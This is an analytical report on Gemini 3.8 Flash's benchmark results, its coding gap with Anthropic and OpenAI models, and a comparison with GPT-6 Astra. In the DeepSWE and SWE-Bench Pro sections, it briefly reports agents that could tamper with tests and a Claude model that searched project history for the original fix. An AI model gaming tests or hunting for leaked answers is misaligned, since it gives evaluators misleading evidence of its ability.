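| GPQA Diamond | Answer very hard science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reason about long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 6% |

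The three agent tests at the top carry half the weight, so 3.8 Flash's improvement in agent work counted heavily. It improved most on τ³-Banking, where an agent has to search a large, unsorted collection of company documents and make the right series of tool calls. To replace a lost card, for instance, the agent might need to find the rule on identity checks, apply it, block the old card and order a new one.

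The 12-point gain on τ³-Banking, which has a weight of 14%, added about 1.7 points to the index. Google's figures for the other two agent tests suggest that each added about 0.6, if Artificial Analysis converted the GDPval-AA rating to points as it now does for a similar test. The three gains add up to about 2.9 points, so gains and losses on the other seven measures must have roughly cancelled out.

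### Google's results outside coding

Google's launch table has 14 rows of test results. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) and *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (Tabbit, 2026) both transcribe it, with matching figures. These are the 11 rows that do not concern coding or terminal work.

| Test | Subject | 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | Opus 5 | Sol |
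|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Finance Agent v2 | Financial analysis | 61.4% | 59.0% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 10.0% | 8.8% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work (Elo rating) | 1545 | 1482 | 1824 | 1710 |
| OSWorld-2.0 | Operating a computer | 59.0% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 62.6% |
| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | 35.0% | 34.0% | 37.0% | 40.0% |
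| HLE-Verified | Expert academic questions | 54.9% | 53.6% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Complex charts | 86.2% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 85.8% |
| LVBench | Long videos | 87.8% | 85.4% | 75.4% | 82.1% |
| BioMysteryBench, human-solvable | Biological data analysis | 88.8% | 87.1% | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| BioMysteryBench, human-difficult | Biological data analysis | 56.5% | 43.5% | 49.4% | 44.7% |
| LABBench2 | Biology research tasks | 86.2% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 82.1% |

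Google drew most attention to its results in finance and law. On a test from the evaluation company Vals AI that gives agents the work of a financial analyst, 3.8 Flash beats Opus 5 by 2.8 points and Sol by 7.6. On a legal test from the legal AI company Harvey, it beats Opus 5 by 3.3 points and Sol by 7.5. These results extend a lead that 3.7 Flash already held over both rivals on the two tests.

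The legal scores are low because Google reports an all-pass rate. A grader checks each piece of work against a list of requirements, and the model gets credit only if the work meets every one. A contract review that finds 29 of 30 required problems scores zero. Artificial Analysis's version of the test has 120 tasks. On a set of that size, a score of 10.0% would mean passing 12 tasks, compared with eight for Opus 5 and three for Sol. The best model in the table fails at least one requirement in nine out of ten tasks, so a lawyer would have to check all its work.

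All-pass scoring also turns small differences in reliability into large differences in score. GDP.pdf, made by the data company Surge AI, uses the same rule for questions about long professional documents. It has 100 tasks and 1,275 requirements, or about 13 per task. If errors were independent, a model that met each requirement 92% of the time would complete about 35% of the tasks, and one that did so 95% of the time would complete about half.

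3.8 Flash does much worse on GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations. Agents can browse the web and run commands to produce finished files. AI judges compare two models' work without knowing which model produced it, and the results are converted into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, the judges would prefer Opus 5's work to 3.8 Flash's about 83% of the time, and Sol's about 72% of the time. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, rated 1584, also ranks above 3.8 Flash.

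These results seem at odds with 3.8 Flash's lead in law, which is also professional work. Differences in scoring may partly explain this. Harvey's test scores work against a list of requirements, while judges comparing work side by side can also favor clearer structure, deeper analysis or a more polished document. 3.8 Flash may be better at covering the required points than at producing the file a judge would choose. But GDP.pdf also uses a list of requirements, and Sol leads there by five points, so scoring can't be the full explanation.

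On OSWorld-2.0, in which a model operates a computer, 3.8 Flash scores 8.4 points higher than 3.7 Flash but 16.4 points lower than Opus 5. Google used a version of the test that gives credit for partly completed tasks. The gap with Opus 5 is larger on Terminal-bench 4.0, which Google lists as a test of general agent ability, where 3.8 Flash scores 19.1% and Opus 5 scores 51.8%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's lead in video is among its most convincing. Google gives it two LVBench scores, 87.8% with an agentic method and 87.1% with a static one, but gives each rival only one. Even the lower score beats Sol by five points and Opus 5 by almost 12. For a company that wants to search or summarise long recordings, this result matters more than the overall index, which has no video test.

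The biology results are less certain than they look. 3.8 Flash's largest lead is 7.1 points over Opus 5, on the difficult half of BioMysteryBench. The scores of all six models in Google's table match fractions with a denominator of 85, which suggests that each model made 85 attempts, perhaps five at each of 17 problems. If so, 3.8 Flash succeeded 48 times and Opus 5 succeeded 42. With so few attempts, chance could easily produce a gap that size. On the easier half, Opus 5 is slightly ahead.

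### Which models and tests Google chose

Google compared 3.8 Flash with Opus 5, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, but not with Fable 5.1. Timing is enough to explain the omission, since Artificial Analysis published its Fable 5.1 results on 1 September, one day before Google's launch, and Opus 5 had led its index in August.

Omitting Fable 5.1 from Google's table still makes 3.8 Flash look closer to the best available model than it was. Fable 5.1 scored three points above Opus 5 on the index, so it would probably have widened some of the gaps in the table and taken the lead in some close rows. It would not have won every row. When Artificial Analysis ran GDP.pdf in September, Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%, two points below Sol.

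Reports also differ on how many tests 3.8 Flash won. Zeeb counted eight of 14, which matches the transcribed table. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) gave nine of 16 but does not explain its count. Counting the two LVBench results separately would give nine wins, and including the table's two price rows would give 16 rows.

Neither total is very informative, because three of the eight wins are by less than half a point:

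| Test | 3.8 Flash | Closest rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-bench 2.1 | 89.4% | Opus 5, 89.1% | 0.3 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 86.2% | Terra, 85.9% | 0.3 |
| HLE-Verified | 54.9% | Sol, 54.5% | 0.4 |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so a lead of 0.3 points is about a quarter of one task, averaged over repeated runs. These three results are better described as ties. That would leave 3.8 Flash with five wins, including the uncertain one in biology. By the same standard, 3.8 Flash ties Opus 5 on Google's main coding test, where it trails by 0.3 points.

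Google's choice of academic test was also favourable. The launch table shows HLE-Verified, on which 3.8 Flash improved slightly. The score on the original Humanity's Last Exam, which fell by 0.3 points, appears in Google Cloud's developer guide instead. If Google used all 2,500 questions, the drop is seven or eight questions, too few to show that the model got worse.

A checked version of the exam is preferable because errors in the answer key penalise models for correct answers. Artificial Analysis later moved to its own refined set, HLE-Diamond. Google presented 3.8 Flash's HLE-Verified score as evidence of multi-step reasoning across many subjects, and the score supports that, since it matches those of two much more expensive models.

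### Why the same test gives different scores

Google Cloud reports a score of 38.1% for 3.8 Flash on τ³-Banking, well below the 45% that Artificial Analysis measured. Google Cloud also reports a smaller gain over 3.7 Flash than Artificial Analysis does.

The version of the test may be one cause. In August Artificial Analysis adopted an update from Sierra, the company behind the test. The update revised the tasks and corrected errors in the grading of agents that recovered after running into trouble. Those errors could have hurt 3.8 Flash's score in particular, because the model tends to check its work and try again. If Google used the older version, it would have recorded a lower score and a smaller gain. However, the guide does not specify the version, and a different effort level or harness could have a similar effect.

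Sol's results on GDP.pdf differ even more. Google's table lists 40.0%, but Artificial Analysis measured 28.2%. 3.8 Flash scores 35.0% in Google's table, so it trails Sol by five points there but would lead by 6.8 points if compared with the Artificial Analysis result.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows how many decisions go into a test of this kind. The firm extracts the text of every page and sends it to the model in a single message, along with pictures of the pages if the model accepts images. It reduces the resolution when the pictures take up too much space and combines several pages into one picture when a provider limits the number of images. Keeping every page at full resolution might make a footnote or a crowded table easier to read, which matters because a model that misreads one number can fail the whole task under all-pass scoring.

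Artificial Analysis runs each GDP.pdf task five times. Google may have run each of the 100 tasks only once per model, because its scores for all six models are whole percentages. If so, the one-point gain from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash could come from a single task.

Google has published two sets of results for Terminal-bench 2.1. 3.8 Flash scores 89.4% in the launch table and 90.8% in the developer guide, while 3.7 Flash scores 85.8% and 81.6%. The apparent improvement is therefore 3.6 or 9.2 points, depending on the source.

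Some figures in Google's September table may come from other testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) links to public leaderboards run by Vals AI and Artificial Analysis for the finance test and GDPval-AA, while Google computed the Gemini scores on Humanity's Last Exam itself. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, most scores for rival models came from their makers' reports, usually at maximum effort. If Google used the same methods for the September table, the finance and GDPval-AA rows are partly independent evidence, and other rows may compare results from different companies' test setups.

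The safest conclusion from Google's table is that 3.8 Flash improves on 3.7 Flash. It scored higher in all 14 rows, and Google had every reason to test its own two models the same way. Comparisons with other companies' models need more caution, especially when the gap is only a few points.

Artificial Analysis has the advantage of testing every model under the same conditions. It also keeps some questions or answers private so that developers cannot train on them. Private material made up only 20% of its index when 3.8 Flash came out, and the firm raised that to 40% two days later. But its results still depend on which tests it includes and on AI graders. Gemini 3.8 Flash is now one of three models that compare work in the firm's AA-Briefcase test, along with Opus 5 and Sol. The firm uses a mixed panel to limit any bias toward models from a judge's own family.

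Arena independently ranks models by having people compare their answers and vote. Tabbit recorded 3.8 Flash at high effort in seventh place for text and 14th for agent work on 3 September. Like the index result, those ranks put it near the leading models but not among the top few.

### Does it guess when it does not know?

A model can score well on most tests and still be unreliable on facts, because guessing can't lower its score when a wrong answer and no answer both score zero. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises wrong answers. Models answer questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and can decline to answer.

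Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 60%, although only 30% of its responses were wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows why the rate should be read alongside accuracy. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. That means it guesses wrongly on a little over half of the questions it can't answer, but it makes relatively few errors overall because it knows most of the answers.

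A low rate does not require much knowledge either. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third at 8%, which it could achieve mainly by declining to answer.

Artificial Analysis gave no hallucination rate for 3.8 Flash in its launch article, and Google DeepMind's model card lists hallucination as a limitation without a number. The closest earlier figure is 61% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, down 31 points from Gemini 3 Flash, according to Search Engine World's *Gemini 3.5 Flash fast answers are not the same as honest answers*. Google released two more main Flash models between 3.5 and 3.8, so the rate may have fallen further. The 4% for Carbon and Argon is a poor guide because they belong to a newer generation. For factual work, it is safest to assume that 3.8 Flash will sometimes invent an answer and to give it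 documents to work from.

### How it ranks in December 2026

3.8 Flash fell in the Artificial Analysis index within days of its release, mainly because the index changed. After the 4 September update, Google ranked seventh among AI companies, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis then dropped τ³-Banking and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0.

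| Model, highest effort | Index at launch | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 41 |

The score for 3.8 Flash comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash vs Mistral Small 4*. Every model scored lower on the harder tests, but 3.8 Flash's gap to Sol grew from two points to six, and its gap to Fable 5.1 grew from seven to 12.

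The change of terminal test explains some of the wider gap. On the old version, 3.8 Flash and Sol both scored about 89%. On the new one, 3.8 Flash scored 19.1% and Sol 37.3%, according to Google. At a weight of 10%, the switch would lower 3.8 Flash's index score by about seven points and Sol's by about five. The new index also removed the banking test that had produced more than half of 3.8 Flash's gain over 3.7 Flash. The old tests had become too easy to separate the best models, so the wider gap is probably more accurate for difficult agent work, though the launch scores may still be the better guide for simpler jobs.

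On version 5.0 of the index, which is even harder, 3.8 Flash scores 31 at high effort, 30 at medium and 22 at low, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash vs Qwen3.5 4B*. The medium score is below the median of 38 for what Artificial Analysis calls similarly priced models, but that group includes every model with a blended price above $1 per million tokens. The group's median output price is $10, well over twice what Google charges for 3.8 Flash.

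3.8 Flash compares less well with newer low-cost models. In early November, Artificial Analysis scored both Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. If those scores come from version 5.0, as the date suggests, 3.8 Flash is five points behind both.

By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* marked 3.8 Flash as deprecated and suggested Gemini 4 Hydrogen instead. Google still offered 3.8 Flash through Google AI Studio at the introductory price, according to the same page. For a new project in December, 3.8 Flash is no longer the obvious Google model to try first. Customers who already use it for video or financial analysis have less reason to switch quickly, and can compare it with Hydrogen on their own work before the price of 3.8 Flash doubles in January.

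## Did it close Google's coding gap with OpenAI and Anthropic?

Gemini 3.8 Flash caught up with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one important kind of programming, making substantial changes to existing programs. It also cost much less than Opus 5 for that work. Both rivals stayed far ahead on longer and more varied technical jobs.

### How far behind Google was

In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Intelligence Index and cost less than half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6 (Dias, 2026, *Nothing is on Fire at Google*). Coding was a weakness, but how much of one depended on the test.

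The table shows scores from May. The first two rows come from Google's launch comparison for 3.5 Flash, which BestHub's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Launches with 4× Speed, Beats Gemini 3.1 Pro* transcribes. The third comes from Datacurve's *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, the first leaderboard for a new test. Datacurve is a startup that builds training data for coding models.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
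|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.3% | 76.2% | 66.1% | 78.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.2% | 55.1% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| DeepSWE | 10% | 28% | 54% | 70% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the four models scored within about ten points of each other. VentureBeat wrote that such results had given companies a "comforting but misleading story" that the top models were all roughly the same. On DeepSWE, the same four models' scores were spread over 60 points, with Google's two at the bottom.

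In April, before DeepSWE came out, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that Google's leaders feared falling behind and were combining some of the company's separate coding projects. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), a Google DeepMind employee who had worked on model training gave one possible cause, saying that Google did not prioritize coding agents while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT.

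These accounts are anonymous, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed their main point. On a 22 July earnings call, an analyst asked him whether Gemini could still compete with the best models. Pichai said it was at the frontier in many respects but that "coding and agentic coding" needed to improve, according to Sophia and Cai in *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*.

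### What Google did about it

By April, Google had formed a coding "strike team" that worked on long programming tasks, such as writing new software from scratch. It was led by Sebastian Borgeaud, who had run the first and largest stage of training for Google's models. Google formed the team partly because its own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, which relays a report by The Information.

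Sergey Brin also told every Gemini engineer to use Google's internal agents for complex work, and Google ranked teams by how much they used its internal coding tool, Jetski. Google trained some of the models behind this work on its private code, so it cannot release them, but they could help its engineers build its public models.

Progress was uneven. In late June, Google changed Gemini's training data to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*. On 5 August, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been directly involved in the strike team, replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, and Hassabis became its chair. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the reorganisation to Google's effort to regain the lead in AI models.

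Google was also improving Antigravity, the harness that many developers would use with its models. It released Antigravity 2.0, a desktop program for running coding agents, on the same day as 3.5 Flash, according to Digital Applied (2026). A company that makes both the model and the harness can adjust each to suit the other, as Anthropic can with Claude Code and OpenAI can with Codex.

The Flash releases brought the clearest gains. On DeepSWE, Google's score rose from 28% with 3.5 Flash in May to 65.3% with 3.7 Flash in August and 73.7% with 3.8 Flash in September. About four fifths of the rise came before 3.8 Flash. The 28% may slightly understate 3.5 Flash's performance, because Datacurve's June chart showed that model at medium effort, while the score for 3.8 Flash is for high effort.

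### How DeepSWE works

DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Datacurve pays programmers who know a project well, often its maintainers, to invent a change that nobody has made to it. Shi (2026), one of Datacurve's founding engineers, explains in the talk *DeepSWE* that a model therefore can't have seen the answer in public code.

The agent receives a copy of the project and a short request, averaging about 2,200 characters. It has no internet access and has to work out for itself which files to change. The task's author also writes a reference solution, which averages 668 lines of code. Agents change seven files on average.

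When the agent finishes, hidden tests check how the changed program behaves. Any correct solution passes, even if its code looks nothing like the reference, but a partial solution fails. Shi gives the example of a request to support two ways of calling a function, one that finishes at once and one that may have to wait. An agent that builds only the first gets no credit. Datacurve saw omissions of this kind in about two thirds of the attempts it examined by Claude models available at the time.

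Version 1.1, from June, kept the tasks but made cheating harder. It tests the agent's changes in a clean environment so the agent cannot tamper with the tests, according to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*. It also removes the project's later history, where an agent might find the answer. Scores stayed close to the first version's, according to Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), so the May results are still a reasonable baseline.

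Every model on the public leaderboard uses the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts the full set of tasks four times. The score, pass@1, is the share of attempts that succeed. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, attempts that run out of time or context count as failures, while those that fail because of a fault on the model provider's side are excluded from the score.

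### The September results

Google's launch table gives these scores for the main coding and terminal tests:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | 89.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 89.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.3% | 85.8% | 11.2% |

On DeepSWE, the top three models are effectively tied. Four runs of 113 tasks make 452 attempts, so the gap between 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 is one or two attempts. Even if every attempt were independent, the margin of error on each score would be about four points either way. 3.8 Flash's improvement over 3.7 Flash is about 38 attempts, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

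Datacurve's own leaderboard listed 3.8 Flash at 73.8% in late September, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*. That is almost the same as the score Google reported, so Google is not the only source for the result.

Shao reported that an average attempt cost $2.36 with 3.8 Flash at high effort and $11.84 with Opus 5 at maximum effort, even though 3.8 Flash took more steps and generated more tokens. Each successful attempt therefore cost about $3.20 with 3.8 Flash and $16 with Opus 5. The 3.8 Flash figure will rise to about $6.40 when Google doubles its prices in January.

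A developer can currently buy five attempts by 3.8 Flash for the price of one by Opus 5. The extra attempts are useful only if the developer can reliably tell which one worked, such as with a good set of tests.

### Why Terminal-Bench 2.1 has two scores

*Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, explains that each task in the benchmark has its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests that check the result. When the paper came out, the best agents scored below 65%. By September, three models scored within a point of 89%.

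Google has not explained why 3.8 Flash scores 89.4% in its launch table but 90.8% in Google Cloud's developer guide. The two scores may come from different harnesses. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for 3.5 Flash states that Google used only Terminus 2, the default harness, on this test, but the Google Cloud guide doesn't name a harness.

However, a harness that simply worked better would have raised 3.7 Flash's score too, and that score is lower in the Google Cloud guide, at 81.6% instead of 85.8%. Either the second setup must have suited the new model and hurt the old one, or Google must have changed something else, such as the effort level. Chance could more easily explain the 1.4-point difference for 3.8 Flash, about one task out of 89, than the 4.2-point difference for 3.7 Flash.

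The 89.4% figure is the better one to compare with rivals' scores, because Google published them in the same table. In an outside test, Vals AI measured 81.3% for 3.8 Flash, according to IntuitionLabs, which took the figure from the benchmark tracker BenchLM. That is about seven fewer tasks solved than Google reported.

Rival models might also score lower in Vals AI's setup, so 3.8 Flash's lower score there does not show that it trails them. The Terminal-Bench team measured 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 78.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, each in its maker's own harness. A change of setup can move a score by eight points, so a lead of 0.3 points means very little.

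### Where 3.8 Flash still trails

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a much harder test. It has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, so the scores Google reported correspond to about 34 solved tasks for Opus 5, 25 for Sol and 13 for 3.8 Flash. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra also beats 3.8 Flash here, with 23.6%, although it trails 3.8 Flash by four points on DeepSWE.

An easy test can hide much of the difference between two models. When version 3.0 came out, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 12.7 points apart on it, compared with 4.9 points on version 2.1. Version 3.0 shares most of its tasks with 4.0.

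On SWE-Bench Pro, 3.8 Flash scored 61.6%, only 1.2 points more than 3.7 Flash and still below the 64.3% that Opus 4.7 had in May. Google Cloud also reports a rise from 48.0% to 51.9% on SWE-Atlas, another software engineering test. Both gains are much smaller than the 8.4-point gain on DeepSWE.

The design of SWE-Bench Pro may explain some of this. Its tasks come from changes that real projects have already accepted, and some of its tests only pass if the code has the same internal structure as the original change. A correct solution organised differently can fail these tests, so better models cannot gain much on the affected tasks.

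Its standard instructions also tell the agent that someone else has taken care of the tests. Shi found that this line discouraged even strong models from testing their work. Since 3.8 Flash improved largely by checking its work more, the line could suppress the checking that helps it on DeepSWE. Google may have used different instructions, however, because in May it ran SWE-Bench Pro with an internal version of Antigravity.

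The comparison with Opus 4.7 is also uncertain because agents on SWE-Bench Pro can sometimes find the original fix in the project's history. Datacurve saw Opus 4.7 look for it in 18% of the attempts it examined, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. Datacurve didn't count how many of these searches succeeded, so their effect on the score is unknown.

### Why can a model match its rivals on one test and trail on another?

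Small differences in reliability per step become large differences in success rate on long jobs. Suppose one model makes a fatal mistake once in 500 steps and another once in 200. They would complete 96% and 90% of 20-step jobs, but only 55% and 22% of 300-step jobs. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, but results on the two versions of Terminal-Bench follow a similar pattern.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSWE tasks are long too. But they vary much less than the newer Terminal-Bench tasks. Each DeepSWE task is a change to an existing program in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust or Go, while the newer Terminal-Bench tasks also include chip designs, formal proofs, engineering drawings, musical scores and business decisions. Gemini 3.8 Flash may be as reliable as Opus 5 at ordinary software but much less reliable at designing a circuit, which would fit the results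 better than length alone.

Time limits may also matter. The Terminal-Bench team gave every task in version 4.0 an eight-hour limit, so the best models now rarely run out of time. A fast model like 3.8 Flash therefore gains less from its speed than it would under a tighter limit. The team also found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes failed because it exceeded its output limit. 3.8 Flash uses many tokens too, so it could have failed some tasks for the same reason.

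### The case that the gap closed

DeepSWE is the best evidence that Google closed the gap. In May, it showed Google's weakness more clearly than the other tests did, and four months later it showed Google level with Anthropic and OpenAI. A separate company wrote the tasks and ran every model in the same harness, and its score for Google's model matched Google's own.

Leaked answers probably don't explain the rise. Datacurve now publishes the tasks with their reference solutions, so a new model could learn them, but 3.8 Flash has a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, two months before DeepSWE appeared. Google could still have used newer material late in training. It could also have trained the model on similar tasks, which would be a legitimate way to improve.

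Google's earlier models may have trailed partly because they tested their own work less often, which training could change. Shi reported that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 wrote their own tests in most DeepSWE attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro did so much less often. Gemini 3.8 Flash checks its work more, which may explain some of its improvement.

Supporters of this view can also point out that Google lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 as a test of general agents. If "coding" means changing software, a weakness in circuit design or engineering drawings is mostly irrelevant. A company that mainly needs new features in a web application could reasonably choose 3.8 Flash and save most of the cost of Opus 5.

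### The case that it did not

A tie on DeepSWE may not mean that 3.8 Flash has caught up, because the test may not distinguish it from models that are much stronger elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model that OpenAI released a day later, scored 74.1% on the same leaderboard, and Anthropic measured 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its own setup. MiniMax, a Chinese company, reported 73.7% for its M3.1 Flash in October. Datacurve designed DeepSWE to separate the leading models, but by autumn several of them had nearly the same score.

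DeepSWE also covers only part of a programmer's work. Shi acknowledges that it has too few tasks on locating bugs or refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Engineers spend a lot of time on both. A model could do well on DeepSWE and still be poor at tracing an unexplained crash through an old program.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the hardest terminal test in Google's table, Opus 5 solved well over twice as many tasks as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's strongest model was Fable 5.1, so even a clear win over Opus 5 would not have shown that Google had caught up.

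There are too few user reports to answer the question. MindStudio collected hands-on tests in which 3.8 Flash did worse in the ordinary Gemini app than in Antigravity, which suggests that its coding results depend heavily on the harness. Zeeb cited two early reviews that recommended dividing the work between models. One favoured 3.8 Flash for agents that work through a large project overnight, and the other expected most companies to use both 3.8 Flash and Opus 5.

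Google's own demonstrations are impressive but selective. In Antigravity, the model built a puzzle game set in a castle, a map of famous landscapes that uses US Geological Survey data, and, from a single prompt, a working version of Google Maps in the style of the 1980s operating system DOS. Google does not say how many attempts it made. Because all three are new programs, they are also limited evidence of how the model handles ten-year-old code that a business depends on.

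Google probably did not have a coding agent as capable as its rivals' best. It trailed by more than 30 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a gap far too large to attribute to the choice of harness without direct evidence. But for the narrower task of making a clearly described change to an existing program, a developer in September 2026 could probably get as good a result from a Google model as from Opus 5.

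### What Gemini 4 added in autumn

Pichai had promised in July that Gemini 4 would include a significantly larger model built to compete at the frontier. Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1 at its highest effort level, about four points more than 3.8 Flash. Among the results LLM Reference had collected by early November, only two versions of Meta's Muse Wonder scored higher, at 78.8% and 79.0%.

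Argon therefore put Google slightly ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic on this test, but that lead is less certain than September's tie. Google ran the test itself, though it used the same harness as Datacurve. Four points is only about five of the 113 tasks, and the comparison with Fable 5.2 relies on separate test runs by two companies.

On 1 October, the day after Google announced Argon, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) relayed a report that the model did worse in real use than its scores suggested. Google defended the model, which most developers could not yet test.

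Argon also costs more than five times as much per token as 3.8 Flash. Its introductory price ended on 30 November, and Google now charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI charges for Sol. Argon will still cost more than two and a half times as much after 3.8 Flash's price rises in January. For code changes like those in DeepSWE, 3.8 Flash offers most of Argon's performance at a much lower token price. Argon makes more sense for jobs where 3.8 Flash has already failed or where a mistake would cost more than the extra tokens.

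## How does it differ from GPT-6 Astra, released a day later?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a flagship model whose tokens cost about 13 times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The two models tied on DeepSWE, which tests changes to existing programs, but Astra was far ahead on more varied agent work. Astra also used so few tokens that it cost less per task at low effort than Flash did at high effort.

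### What OpenAI released

On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI presents the model as the best available for software engineering, cybersecurity and computer use, which means operating programs through their screens as a person would. Astra scored 72.6% on an offline version of OSWorld 2.0, with a simulated time of roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

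OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas, its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The quote in the Axios headline is from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who told reporters he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The company has not officially called Astra AGI, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026).

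Astra still fails many office tasks. In OpenAI's own results, it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that it met every requirement in only 31% of attempts on GDP.pdf. Neither result includes a human score, so they don't establish whether Brockman is right. Google made no claim like Brockman's for 3.8 Flash, which it called its "most intelligent workhorse model".

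### Price, access and specifications

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $0.75 | $10.00 |
| Cached input | $0.075 | $1.00 |
| Output | $3.75 | $50.00 |
| Context window | 1,048,576 tokens | 1,050,000 tokens |
| Longest reply | 65,536 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Accepts | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images |
| Effort levels | 3 | 5 |
| Knowledge cutoff | March 2026 | April 2026 |

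Astra's token prices will still be almost seven times Flash's after Google doubles its rates in January. OpenAI also sells a fast mode that runs at up to twice the speed for twice the price.

Developers, companies and paying consumers could use Flash on launch day. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity access program. A day later it began adding customers on Business plans and on Pro plans costing $100 or $200 a month, with $20 Plus subscribers to follow, according to Hall (2026), *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. If a notice from the reseller APIYI, *gpt-6-astra is live in both the default and svip groups* (2026), is accurate, Astra had reached OpenAI's API by 5 September, so most developers waited only a day or two.

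Two other differences could matter more to a buyer than that short wait. Astra does not accept audio or video, so a company would have to convert recordings into text or still images before using it to search them. OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions and cyber misuse, and warns that these checks can interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, a user may be able to review a paused task and continue it. In the API, the task stops, so a company running agents overnight would need a way to detect and restart stopped tasks.

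### Coding and agent results

OpenAI's launch page gives scores for both models on eight measures:

| Test | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 73.8% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19.1% | 57.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 56.3% | 64.5% |
| Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 61.2 | 67.0 |
| Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 58.7 | 61.2 |
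| GPQA Diamond | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| HealthBench Professional | 52.1% | 63.4% |

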